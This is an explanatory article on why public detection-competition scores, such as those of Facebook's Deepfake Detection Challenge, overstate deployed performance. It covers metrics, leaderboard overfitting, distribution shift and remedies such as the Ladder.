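# Why public detection competition scores overstate deployed performance

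## What does a detection competition measure?

A detection competition is a public contest to write a program that picks out one kind of item from a mixed collection, such as faked videos among genuine ones, malicious files among harmless ones, machine-written essays among human ones, or abusive posts among ordinary ones. The organiser supplies examples, entrants build the programs (detectors), and the organiser ranks them by how well they do on items whose true class only the organiser knows. Some of these contests are large. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports that 2,114 teams entered the challenge, which Facebook set up to find programs that recognise face-swapped video.

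A winning score describes how one program did on one fixed set of items under one scoring formula. A prospective user wants to know the program's deployed performance, which is how many fakes it will catch and how many genuine items it will wrongly flag in the material it is used on, at the cut-off its operator has set. Deployed performance is often much worse than the score. Several separate mechanisms can produce the difference, and telling them apart requires knowing how the score is produced.

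### How a competition runs

The organiser splits a collection of items into a training set and a test set, publishes the training set with labels showing which items are fakes, and withholds the test set's labels. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes the usual format, in which entrants can download the test items and submit one guess per item. In other contests, entrants submit their program and the organiser runs it, so outsiders never see the test items. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023), a guide to running competitions, recommends this format when the data are private.

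Entrants may submit many times. After each submission, a server computes a score and updates the public leaderboard, a ranking that everyone can see during the contest. This feedback helps people improve their detectors, but it also leaks a little information about the hidden labels each time. For that reason Kaggle, the most widely used competition platform, splits the test set into a public part and a private part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) describes the procedure. Kaggle shuffles the two parts together, so that entrants should not know which items belong to which, and scores each submission on both. It shows only the public scores during the contest, then releases the private scores at the end to decide the winner.

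The *Overview of the 2024 ALTA Shared Task* (2024) describes a different arrangement, used in a contest on spotting AI-written sentences. Each participant could submit up to 100 runs in a development phase with a leaderboard, and then had three submissions on a new test set, which alone determined the final ranking. Caps like these slow the leak of information about the test data but don't stop it entirely, since teams can coordinate or register several accounts, as *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* warns.

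### The metrics, on ten invented clips

Most detectors give each item a score, often meant as the probability that the item is fake. Someone has to choose a threshold to turn these scores into decisions. The detector then flags every item that scores at or above the threshold and passes the rest. The following example uses invented scores from a deepfake detector for ten clips, five of them fake, with the threshold at 0.5.

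| Clip | Score | Truth | Result at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | fake | hit |
| 2 | 0.90 | fake | hit |
| 3 | 0.80 | fake | hit |
| 4 | 0.70 | genuine | false alarm |
| 5 | 0.65 | fake | hit |
| 6 | 0.55 | genuine | false alarm |
| 7 | 0.40 | genuine | correct pass |
| 8 | 0.30 | fake | miss |
| 9 | 0.20 | genuine | correct pass |
| 10 | 0.10 | genuine | correct pass |

That makes four hits, one miss, two false alarms and three correct passes. *Recall*, also called the true positive rate, is the share of fakes that the detector flags, 4 out of 5, or 0.8. The *false positive rate* is the share of genuine clips that it flags, 2 out of 5, or 0.4. *Precision* is the share of flagged clips that are fake, 4 out of 6, or about 0.67. *Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that are right, 7 out of 10, or 0.7.

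All four depend on the threshold. Raising it to 0.6 means clip 6 is no longer a false alarm, so the false positive rate halves to 0.2 and precision rises to 0.8, while recall stays at 0.8. Recall means little without the false positive rate, because a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1. At 0.6, this detector misses one fake in five and flags one genuine clip in five. The error rate at the threshold where these two rates are equal is the *equal error rate* (EER). Here it is 0.2, and lower is better.

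Other metrics do not require choosing a threshold. *AUC* is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a random fake scores above a random genuine clip. The ten clips form 25 such pairs, and the fake scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Average precision* is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It can be computed by hand as the mean of the precision at each fake, going down the list from the top. Here those values are 1, 1, 1, 4/5 and 5/8, and their mean is 0.885. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, the average precision of a random ranking is the fraction of targets in the data, which is 0.5 here and would be 0.01 in a collection with one fake per hundred clips.

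*Log loss* measures the probabilities themselves. A fake with score p contributes −ln(p), a genuine clip contributes −ln(1 − p), and the metric is the mean over all items. Our detector gets 0.486, compared with about 0.693 for a program that always answers 0.5. Confident mistakes raise the log loss sharply. If the detector had given clip 8 a score of 0.01 instead of 0.30, every entry in the last column of the table would stay the same, but the log loss would rise to 0.826, worse than the program that always answers 0.5.

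The best metric for ranking entries may be a poor guide for an operator. Dolhansky and colleagues ranked by log loss because they needed only a relative measure, and because a version of precision adjusted for how rare deepfakes are in practice gave extremely small and rather noisy values. Precision depends on the *base rate*, the share of all items that are true targets, but recall and the false positive rate do not, because each is calculated from items of one class only. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives a 20-item example in which precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33 when the targets go from half the items to a quarter, with recall and false positive rate unchanged.

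### The assumption behind a test score

A detector's score on a few thousand items is useful mainly as an estimate of its performance on untested items. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists the conditions under which that estimate is sound. The test data must be independent of the detector, which means that nobody used the data to build or choose it. There must also be enough test items, and they must be drawn independently from the same distribution as future items.

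The last condition is the easiest to meet. Take k detectors, all fixed before anyone has seen a result on the test set, and n independent test items. Blum and Hardt give the standard bound for error rates:

Pr(some detector's test error is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With one detector and 4,000 items, the chance that the measured error rate is more than three percentage points from the true one is at most 0.0015. With a hundred detectors, the chance that any of them is off by more than four points is below 0.001. Chance is therefore a weak explanation for a large gap, provided the items are independent, which they sometimes aren't. Roelofs and colleagues found a contest with about 4,000 test items that all derived from seven people, which makes the effective sample size far smaller than 4,000.

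The other two conditions matter more, and competitions make both harder to meet. The bound no longer holds once an entrant uses earlier scores on the same items to design the next detector, a practice that leaderboards encourage. The bound also applies only to the distribution that the test items came from. The statistician David Hand, in his 2006 paper *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, suspected that the assumption of an unchanged distribution was "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". He had in mind ordinary prediction problems such as credit scoring, where hardly anyone is trying to defeat the classifier.

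### What can come between the score and the use

Picking the entry that scored best on a set of test items inflates the score, even if real-world conditions stay the same, because the choice partly rewards luck on those items. If a hundred entrants tossed coins over the ten clips above, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one of them would get nine or more right and top the leaderboard. Roelofs and colleagues call the inflation from reusing a test set in this way *adaptive overfitting*.

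A detector's score may not hold when the source of the data changes. Test items come from particular cameras, actors, editing programs or web forums, and a detector may rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that separates the classes in that collection but isn't a sign of what the detector is meant to find. If every genuine clip in a dataset came from one model of phone, a detector could recognize genuine clips by that phone's compression pattern, but this would fail for genuine clips filmed with another phone. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data used to develop a detector and the data it meets later, whether or not a shortcut is involved.

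Deployed performance also depends on the base rate and the threshold. Contest organisers often make half the test items fakes, but fakes may be very rare in use. Precision falls with the base rate, even if the detector is as accurate on each class as before. A fixed threshold can fail at any base rate. Suppose footage from a new camera halves every score our detector gives. The order of the clips is the same, so the AUC is still 0.84, and the EER and average precision don't change either. But the highest score is now 0.475, so at the old threshold of 0.5 the detector flags nothing and recall falls from 0.8 to zero.

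The material a detector sees changes over time, even when the source stays nominally the same. Hand's example was lending, where banks rebuild their scoring rules every few months because their customers change. That drift is unplanned, but someone who makes fakes or malware can deliberately try variants against the detector and release the ones that pass. A test set that the organiser collected before the detector existed cannot contain those variants.

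*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2020) lists ten pitfalls, and the review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading them before designing an experiment. Most of the ten fall under the causes above. Inaccurate labels are an exception. They can distort both the competition score and any later attempt to check the detector in use, where the correct labels for most items may never be known.

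These causes can add up, and they can also overlap. A new face-swapping program is both a change of source and a result of passing time, and if its makers tuned it to evade detectors, it is also an opponent's response. In the example of the halved scores, the new camera caused the loss of recall, but an operator could restore the old recall of 0.8, with a single false alarm, by moving the threshold to 0.3. Whether we attribute the loss to the source or to the threshold is partly a matter of convention.

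Competition and deployment scores can't be directly compared if they use different metrics. For example, the difference between a log loss of 0.2 on a leaderboard and a precision of 0.3 in use is meaningless. Even two accuracy figures can mislead if the base rates differ, since a program that flags nothing is 99% accurate when one item in a hundred is fake. Attributing a gap to a cause requires computing the same metric in both settings and, as far as possible, changing one condition at a time.

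### Two kinds of private test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, offer a way to do this accounting for part of the list. They studied image classifiers, but the identity holds for any detector and any single loss (a metric on which lower is better), measured on an old test set and a new one:

old test loss − new test loss = (old test loss − loss on the old source) + (loss on the old source − loss on the new source) + (loss on the new source − new test loss)

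"Loss on a source" means the average loss over everything that source could supply, which nobody can observe directly. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the part due to tuning on the old test items, plus some luck. The second is the distribution gap, and the third is sampling error, which is small if the new test set is large. Recht and colleagues note that it is unclear how to separate the first two for a single model. They instead compare many models of different ages, reasoning that later models have had more tuning and should show a larger drop in performance if tuning is the cause.

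A competition can separate the effect of tuning from the effect of a new source by drawing its private test items at random from the same pool as the public ones. The source then stays the same, so any systematic fall from public to private score points to tuning. Roelofs and colleagues rely on this to measure it. The private score is a good estimate of performance on more items from the same pool. It doesn't measure performance on new sources, at other base rates, in later years or against opponents, because the public and private items are alike in all those respects, so a detector can keep its score on the private set and still fail soon after deployment.

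Other organisers build the private set from different material. The hidden test set in the *DeeperForensics Challenge 2020 on Real-World Face Forgery Detection* (2021) was deliberately more varied than the public training data, and half of the private clips in Facebook's challenge came from the internet. Scores on such a set are a better guide to deployed performance, at least if the operator's material resembles what the organiser collected. But a drop from the public score is harder to interpret, because tuning and the new material may both have contributed. Organisers can separate these effects by also including items from the original pool in the private set and publishing a score for each part.

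## What happened in the Deepfake Detection Challenge?

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge mixed familiar and unfamiliar material in its private test set, and the organisers later published scores for each kind. Readers can therefore see where the winning detectors lost performance, which few other contests allow. The detectors and the fakes date from 2019 and 2020, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern is still instructive.

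Facebook announced the contest in September 2019 with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, an industry body called the Partnership on AI, and several universities. The prize money totaled $1 million, half of it for first place. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the official announcement, reports that 2,114 teams submitted 35,109 models before the contest closed on 31 March 2020. Facebook spent April and May testing the final entries on clips that no entrant had seen, and named the winners on 12 June.

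### The clips

Facebook paid 3,426 people to be filmed talking in ordinary rooms and outdoors, and used 960 of them in the dataset. It made most of the fakes with a deepfake autoencoder, the type of program behind most deepfakes at the time. The program learns one encoder and two decoders. The encoder reduces a face to features such as pose and lighting, and each decoder redraws one person's face from those features. Encoding a frame of one person and passing the result through the other person's decoder produces the second person's face in the first person's pose. The remaining fakes came from several other methods, some deliberately crude.

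Dolhansky and colleagues describe how the sets differed. The private set had two halves, called here the actor half and the internet half.

| Set | Clips | Share fake | People | What was new to the detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 119,154 | 84% | 486 actors | – |
| Public test | 4,000 | 50% | 214 other actors | One extra face-swap method, StyleGAN; distortions and overlays |
| Private test, actor half | 5,000 | 50% | 260 further actors | More kinds of overlay, but no StyleGAN |
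| Private test, internet half | 5,000 | 50% | People in online videos | Deepfakes and genuine videos from the internet |

Facebook added effects to about 79% of the clips in each test set, such as blur, a lower frame rate or text drifting across the picture, but added none to the training clips. The private set included some effects that the public set lacked, such as greyscale and the dog-face and flower-crown filters common on social media. Facebook also stamped the logos of YouTube deepfake channels on some genuine clips, and never on fakes, to mislead detectors that had been trained on YouTube material against the rules. It put makeup tutorials, paintings and other difficult cases into the private set, so that set was not a random sample of what people upload.

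The change in the share of fakes mattered too, because the ranking used log loss. An entry that answered 0.84 for every clip, matching the share of fakes in the training set, would have scored about 1.0 on either test set, much worse than the 0.693 from always answering 0.5. On the private set, 40% of submissions had a log loss above 0.69, no better than always answering 0.5.

### Two models, and two puzzling percentages

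Facebook's announcement reported that the best model on the public test set scored 82.56% and that the winner scored 65.18% on the private set. These were different models. The winning model, by machine-learning engineer Selim Seferbekov, had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the next four finishers had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th. The announcement did not name the public leader, so the 17-point difference does not measure how far any single detector's score fell.

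Many accounts confused the two. Neowin's *Facebook announces the results of its Deepfake Detection Challenge* credited Seferbekov's model with both scores. VentureBeat quoted Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, telling reporters that "the winning models were 82% accuracy". The mistake later appeared in research papers. Khan, Artusi and Dai (2021) wrote in *Adversarially robust deepfake media detection using fused convolutional neural network predictions* that the winning model had a public score of 82.56% and scored 65% on videos "in the wild".

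It is also doubtful that either figure is an accuracy. Facebook's announcement called them accuracy, but the download page for the data, Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020), gives the same two numbers as average precision. Neither label fits the other evidence. After the contest, Trabelsi, Pic and Dugelay re-ran the five winning programs on the actor half of the private set, which Facebook had released. They report in *Improving Deepfake Detection by Mixing Top Solutions of the DFDC* that Seferbekov's program got 92.68% of those clips right. If it had guessed at random on the internet clips, its accuracy over the whole private set would still have been about 71%. An overall accuracy of 65.18% would mean that it got only 38% of the internet clips right, far worse than chance. Average precision doesn't fit either, because Facebook said that no entrant reached 70% on the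 private set, yet Dolhansky and colleagues report an average precision of 0.753 for the best models on the internet half alone, which was the harder half.

The percentages are almost certainly log losses on a different scale, a third reading that fits almost exactly. Seferbekov's private log loss was 0.42798, and e^−0.42798 is 0.6518. Khan and colleagues give the top log loss on the public leaderboard as 0.19207, which converts in the same way to 82.5%. On this scale, a score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the right answers, and always answering 0.5 scores 50%. The score is therefore easy to mistake for accuracy, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. Kahn (2020), in *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes*, described the two test sets correctly but reported that the best program was right "just 65% of the time", which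 probably understates its accuracy.

Facebook also removed the top two entries in the preliminary private standings for using outside data that the rules did not allow. One came from a team called All Faces Are Real, which had assembled face images from openly licensed YouTube videos and a public collection of Flickr portraits. Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020) records the team's complaint that Facebook had asked for written permission from every person pictured, which nobody could get for a public dataset. The team still placed seventh on the final list. The outside data may help explain why these two entries had ranked highest, given what the breakdown below shows about unfamiliar sources, but two entries are too few to establish that.

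### Where the winners lost performance

The table gives the five winners' log losses, overall and for each half of the private set. The last two columns give each detector's precision on the internet half, at the thresholds where it catches 10% and 90% of that half's fakes.

| Team | Public rank | Log loss, whole private set | Log loss, actor half | Log loss, internet half | Precision at recall 0.1 | Precision at recall 0.9 |
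|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.4279 | 0.1983 | 0.6605 | 0.980 | 0.539 |
| WM | 37 | 0.4284 | 0.1787 | 0.6805 | 0.929 | 0.578 |
| NtechLab | 6 | 0.4345 | 0.1703 | 0.7039 | 0.980 | 0.554 |
| Eighteen years old | 10 | 0.4347 | 0.1882 | 0.6831 | 0.984 | 0.563 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.4371 | 0.2157 | 0.6621 | 0.965 | 0.552 |

On the internet half, the winning model, Seferbekov's, had a log loss of 0.6605, only slightly better than the 0.693 from always answering 0.5. NtechLab's log loss was worse than 0.693. All five models did well on the actor half. On the scale of the headline percentages, Seferbekov's model scored 82.0% on the actor half and 51.7% on the internet half. Its actor score is almost the same as the public leader's 82.56%, so the internet videos can account for the whole 17-point difference.

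In the write-up on GitHub's *DFDC* page, the Medics gave the public log loss of their combined model as 0.253. They scored slightly better overall on the private actor clips, at 0.2157, even though the actors and some of the overlays were new. The two scores aren't perfectly comparable, since the private set left out the StyleGAN fakes, which may have been harder or easier than the rest. There is also a selection effect, because Dolhansky and colleagues published the breakdown only for the five entries that did best on the private set. An entry whose public score depended more on tuning would be less likely to appear among them. For these five, though, the change of source is a far better explanation than tuning.

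Entrants did tune their methods to the public leaderboard. Seferbekov writes in his notes on his entry, copied at Ecosyste.ms' *A prize winning solution for DFDC challenge*, that he kept to a simple frame-by-frame method because more complex ones "did not work so well on public leaderboard". He also used a rule to combine the scores of the 32 frames he took from each clip. If at least 13 frames scored above 0.8, he averaged only those; if more than nine-tenths scored below 0.2, he averaged only those. The rule lowered one network's public log loss from 0.25 to 0.22. It makes the answers more extreme, which lowers log loss when the detector is usually right but could raise it on material where the detector is often wrong.

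Overconfidence can account for only a small part of the gap between the winner's log loss of 0.66 on the internet half and his 0.20 on the actor half. The detectors could still tell internet fakes from genuine videos to some extent, since the best models had an AUC of 0.734 on that half, well above the 0.5 of guessing. But if the scores of fakes and genuine videos follow two bell curves of equal width, even perfectly adjusted probabilities at that AUC would give a log loss of about 0.60. The bell curves are an assumption, and the best AUC may belong to another entrant, in which case adjusting the winner's probabilities would probably have helped him even less.

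With the threshold set to catch 90% of the fakes, the five winning models had a precision of between 0.54 and 0.58 on the internet clips. Flagging every clip would have given 0.5, because half of them were fake. At that threshold, Seferbekov's model wrongly flagged 77% of the genuine clips, and WM's, the best of the five on this measure, wrongly flagged 66%. A moderation team using the same threshold would review most of the genuine videos. Fakes are far rarer in ordinary traffic, so nearly everything the team reviewed there would be genuine.

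The detectors were much more useful when the threshold was set to catch only one fake in ten. At that setting, Seferbekov's model would flag about 250 of the 2,500 internet fakes and only about five of the 2,500 genuine videos. But an operator would have to find that threshold without knowing the labels, and would miss the other 90% of fakes. Dolhansky and colleagues also give precision at a middle level of recall, where the five detectors range from 0.63 to 0.82, but they label that level 0.3 in the column header and 0.5 in the caption. The caption is more likely to be correct, because Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues (2019) used recall levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 when they introduced the contest's data in *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset*.

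### Did the ranking carry over?

Facebook's researchers drew a more favourable conclusion than the headline scores suggest. Entries that did well on the public set also tended to do well on the private one, and those that did well on actor clips tended to do well on internet clips. Kahn reports that the researchers took this as a sign that the same techniques would work in the real world, including on deepfakes made by new methods. Dolhansky and colleagues cite the AUC of 0.734 and average precision of 0.753 as evidence that a detector trained only on the contest's data can generalise to real deepfakes.

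Public and private rankings were correlated. Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias report in *DeepFake Detection Challenge, Pt. II* that the log loss of their entry for the research group IQT Labs worsened from 0.44 in public to 0.56 in private, but the entry dropped only one place because almost everyone else's score had worsened too. The five winners had all been in the top 2% of the public leaderboard, so a shortlist of its top forty detectors would have included all of them.

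I think the favourable reading is right about that, but it concerns a different question. Many of the thousands of entries did no better than a constant guess, so the correlation across them mostly shows that programs that fail to spot Facebook's own fakes also miss other people's.

The top five entries, the ones a buyer would choose between, ranked in nearly the opposite order on the actor half of the test as on the internet half. NtechLab was the best of the five on actor clips and the worst on internet clips, while The Medics were last on actor clips and second on internet clips. Part of this reversal comes from how the top five were selected. Entries were ranked by total score, so one that was weak on one half could reach the top five only if it was strong on the other. The margins were also tiny. Seferbekov beat WM by 0.0004, about as much as a detector's score would worsen if it gave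 the right answer on a single clip a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.5.

A preserved ranking also doesn't show how well the detectors perform, since all of them could lose most of their ability on new material and stay in the same order. An AUC of 0.734 supports the claim that some ability carried over from the actor clips to the internet, but it is far below what the same programs achieved on the actor clips. Schroepfer's expectations were modest. He told reporters that even an imperfect detector could deter less skilled forgers and reduce the work of human reviewers. He also said Facebook would borrow ideas from the winning program without putting it into production, partly so that people could not study it to learn how to trick the system. Facebook's academic partners had already begun testing the winning models for such weaknesses.

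It is unclear why the internet videos were so much harder. Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after Deepfake Detection Challenge* complained at the time that the main results were hard to interpret, and the later paper only partly resolved this. Dolhansky and colleagues did not report errors on fakes and genuine videos separately, so the cause could be unfamiliar face-swapping software, unfamiliar genuine footage, or the way websites compress both. Facebook never released the internet clips, so outsiders cannot check.

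Trabelsi and colleagues tested the five winners on another unfamiliar source, 1,000 altered and 1,000 original videos from an older research collection. Four of the five fell to between 71% and 81% accuracy, from 91% or more on the actor half. The model by the team Eighteen years old, which placed fourth in the competition, got 92%, about the same as on the actor half. The researchers left it out of their later experiments on this collection to avoid a possible bias. Seferbekov's model, the best of the five on Facebook's internet videos, ranked fourth of the five on this collection with 75%. A detector's result on one unfamiliar source is therefore an uncertain guide to its result on another.

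## How much of the gap comes from tuning to the leaderboard?

In the deepfake contest, the unfamiliar internet videos can account for almost the whole gap, even though entrants tuned their detectors to the public leaderboard. Tuning also seems to have little effect in other contests, usually raising scores by about one percentage point or less when there are thousands of test items and ordinary entrants. Much larger gains are possible in theory, and researchers have produced them by deliberately attacking leaderboards.

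Two things can inflate a leading score: luck, which needs no feedback, and adaptive overfitting, which does.

### The best of many scores

Suppose that 2,114 teams, the number that entered Facebook's contest, each submit one detector with a true accuracy of 80%. With 4,000 independent test items, the standard error of each measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 4,000), or about 0.63 percentage points. Most teams will score close to 80%, but the luckiest will top the leaderboard. The best of k scores is expected to exceed the true accuracy by at most the standard error times √(2 ln k). For 2,114 teams, √(2 ln k) is about 3.9, so the expected excess is at most about 2.5 points.

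Doubling the number of teams would raise the limit only to 2.6 points. The number of test items matters far more. With 90 items, the best of the same 2,114 teams would typically get 84 right, an accuracy of 93%, which is 13 points above its true accuracy.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a related problem, the "winner's curse", in tests of language models. When a developer tries many prompts on the same benchmark questions and reports the best score, that score can overstate how well the chosen prompt will do on new questions.

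The 17-point difference in the deepfake contest is about seven times the 2.5-point limit, which suggests that luck was a minor cause. The comparison is rough because the contest's percentages are probably not accuracies and the two scores belong to different detectors. The 4,000 public clips also showed only 214 people, so they were not fully independent. In the extreme case, where a detector got either all of a person's clips right or all of them wrong, the limit would be 10.7 points. Real teams also differed in skill and often used similar methods, both of which would usually make the inflation smaller.

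The formula does not apply once entrants learn from their scores, and this feedback is its most important omission. Counting each of the 35,109 submitted models as a separate entrant would raise the limit only to 2.9 points, but that figure still leaves out feedback.

### What feedback makes possible

An entrant can climb a leaderboard without knowing anything about the subject. Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack on a contest with two classes. The attacker submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and then submits their majority vote. Each kept submission matches the hidden labels used for the public leaderboard slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages into a higher score.

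With 4,000 public items, each kept submission is right on about 50.6% of them. If the attacker starts with 1,000 random submissions and keeps about 500, the majority vote of those 500 will be right on about 61% of the public items. It will still be right only half the time on any other items, since the scores carried no information about them. Without voting, the best of the 1,000 submissions would be right on only about 52.6% of the public items.

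Blum and Hardt prove that the inflation from this attack grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of public items. Quadrupling the submissions therefore roughly doubles the inflation. Rounding the displayed scores helps only if the rounding error is at least about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items. Kaggle was rounding to five decimal places, which is too fine to help.

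### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy depends on asking less of the leaderboard. Earlier theoretical work had shown that no efficient method can keep giving accurate scores for a very long series of submissions if each one may depend on the scores before it. But a leaderboard only has to show the best result so far. Blum and Hardt therefore define *leaderboard error* as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the best loss on display and the lowest true loss among the submissions so far:

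leaderboard error = max over t of | (min over i ≤ t of R(fᵢ)) − Rₜ |

Here R(fᵢ) is the true loss of submission i, its loss on the whole source, and Rₜ is the number on display after submission t. Their algorithm, the Ladder, keeps this error small by giving feedback only on clear improvements:

1. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as one percentage point.
2. For each new submission, the server computes the loss on the public items.
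3. If this loss is lower than the best on display by more than η, the server displays the new loss, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise the server displays the old best again, so the entrant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

The displayed loss can fall only about 1/η times, so entrants get little information however often they submit. This limits how many different detectors the feedback could lead them to build, and the ordinary bound for detectors not adapted to the test can therefore cover all of them at once. With a well-chosen η, the leaderboard error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which depends on the number of submissions, k, only through a logarithm. No method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n), even if entrants ignore the feedback.

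These formulas are more useful for understanding how the error grows than for bounding it in a real contest. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 items, Blum and Hardt's theorem guarantees only that the displayed loss is within about 22 points of the true loss. The Ladder did much better when they simulated the majority-vote attack on 4,000 public labels, with an error no larger than luck would produce among that many random submissions. They used a version that needs no step size, in which a submission must beat the previous best by more than the standard error of the difference between the two.

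The Ladder's weak point is that it releases a real score whenever a submission improves. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, exploited this in small contests where the task was to predict a number from many measurements. Their attacker submits a series of models that each use one measurement and notes which model was the last to improve the displayed score. The attacker then keeps that measurement, tries adding each of the others to it, and keeps building the model this way.

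A test of the attack used 120 simulated cases and 1,000 measurements unrelated to the outcome. The public leaderboard was based on about 40 of the cases. After ten rounds, the leaderboard showed a mean squared error of about 0.4, although the expected error on new cases was about 1. The attack took nearly 10,000 submissions, and it works only if the organiser doesn't limit them.

Adding noise to the feedback makes such attacks harder. Chaibub Neto and colleagues average the score over random resamples of the test items before releasing it. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, adds random noise to both the comparison and the released score, which improves the guaranteed error from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−2/5), ignoring logarithmic factors. He also proves that no method can improve on n^(−1/3) if the scores it releases are always close to the actual test scores.

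Leaderboards that report several criteria are harder to protect against tuning. A submission that is mediocre overall may still be the best under some weighting of the criteria, so many more submissions count as improvements and receive feedback. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that the number of test items needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until the number of items reaches the order of √k.

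Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Their attacker submitted thousands of random combinations of two existing models, and saw scores on the individual criteria only for combinations that no earlier one had beaten on every criterion. In 95% of trials, the attacker's final entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. A detection contest that publishes a separate score for each forgery method or language would give entrants similar feedback. They leave open how often ordinary developers run into the problem.

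### What entrants do in practice

Most entrants are trying to build a good detector, and few would submit random labels. Roelofs and colleagues measured how much ordinary entrants overfit by comparing public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Most of these contests split their test items at random.

The first test covered all the submissions to each contest. If tuning to the leaderboard were widespread, public scores would keep rising while private scores levelled off. In 33 of the 34 contests that used accuracy, the two rose together almost one for one. The largest of these contests had 35,247 submissions.

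Tuning should be most visible among the leaders, so the next comparison covered only the top tenth of submissions by public score. In two of the four largest contests scored on accuracy, the public and private scores still matched closely. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, the public scores were about one point higher than the private ones. In a speech-recognition contest, they were lower by about the same amount.

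Finally, they found that the differences were often larger than a random split of the items would produce. The top submissions departed most from chance and each team's first submission departed least, which is the order that tuning would create. But with nearly 200,000 test items, as in the insurance contest, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. The calculation also treats submissions as independent, although many teams use the same software. Most likely, some tuning took place but had little effect on accuracy.

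In most accuracy contests, the public and private scores, averaged over all submissions, were within two points of each other, and either could be higher. In five contests, the public score was higher by more than that. One of these had not split its items at random, and another had recordings from only seven people. The other three had tiny test sets, with 90 public items in one and 100 and 209 private items in the other two. The gap was also smaller among the very best submissions, which is not what tuning would produce. Facebook's public test set had 4,000 items, fewer than the 10,000 that Roelofs and colleagues suggest as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

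The gaps reported in a later review of Kaggle's data include more than the effect of tuning to the leaderboard. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) reports that private scores typically differ from public ones by 5–10% of the range of public scores, which would be two to four points on a leaderboard that runs from 50% to 90% accuracy. This figure covers differences in either direction, so it includes lucky rises and random noise as well as falls. It also includes contests whose private items came from a different source. One of the largest gaps was in the trading firm Optiver's stock-market contest, where the private scores came from prices recorded after entries had closed. Another was in a brain-tumour contest with only about 310 samples, where the scores were barely distinguishable from guessing.

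### Ten years on the same test

A contest lasts a few months, but researchers may reuse a benchmark for years. Recht and colleagues tested the effect of this reuse on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that image-recognition researchers had competed on for almost a decade. They built new test sets from the same sources, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every classifier they tried did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

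The more accurate classifiers tended to lose less on the new tests, whereas the later ones should have lost the most if years of tuning had caused these drops. The best classifier on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much weaker one fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the rankings hardly changed.

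Recht and colleagues found that small choices in selecting the images could produce drops of this size. They asked paid annotators whether each candidate image matched its label, then built test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original ImageNet test when they matched the new images to the old ones on the share of annotators who said yes, but 2.1 points higher when they chose the images with the highest shares.

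The matching was biased. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, point out that a share based on about ten annotators is noisy. An image with a high share may be easy, or it may be a harder one that happened to get lenient annotators. The second kind was more common among the new candidates because ImageNet's creators had already filtered theirs. The new test set therefore ended up with harder images, even though its measured shares appeared to match the old set's. With 40 fresh annotators per image, the average share was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias left only 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

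Recht and colleagues note that their test could miss one form of overfitting, in which tuning inflates every classifier's score by about the same amount. After the correction by Engstrom and colleagues, this could explain only a few percentage points of the accuracy gap on ImageNet, and other differences between the two sets of images may explain some of those.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image, signal and text datasets to measure how much this tuning inflates scores. In each run they trained 30 versions of a model with different settings, then compared the version that did best on the test set with the one they would have picked using separate data. The two methods chose equally good versions, nearly always the same one, in 48% of runs on CIFAR-10 but only 13% on MRPC, a small text dataset. The average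 inflation was usually smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and the ranking of the models barely changed. But trying thirty random settings is a mild form of tuning, and a competition entrant could try many more and use each score to choose the next.

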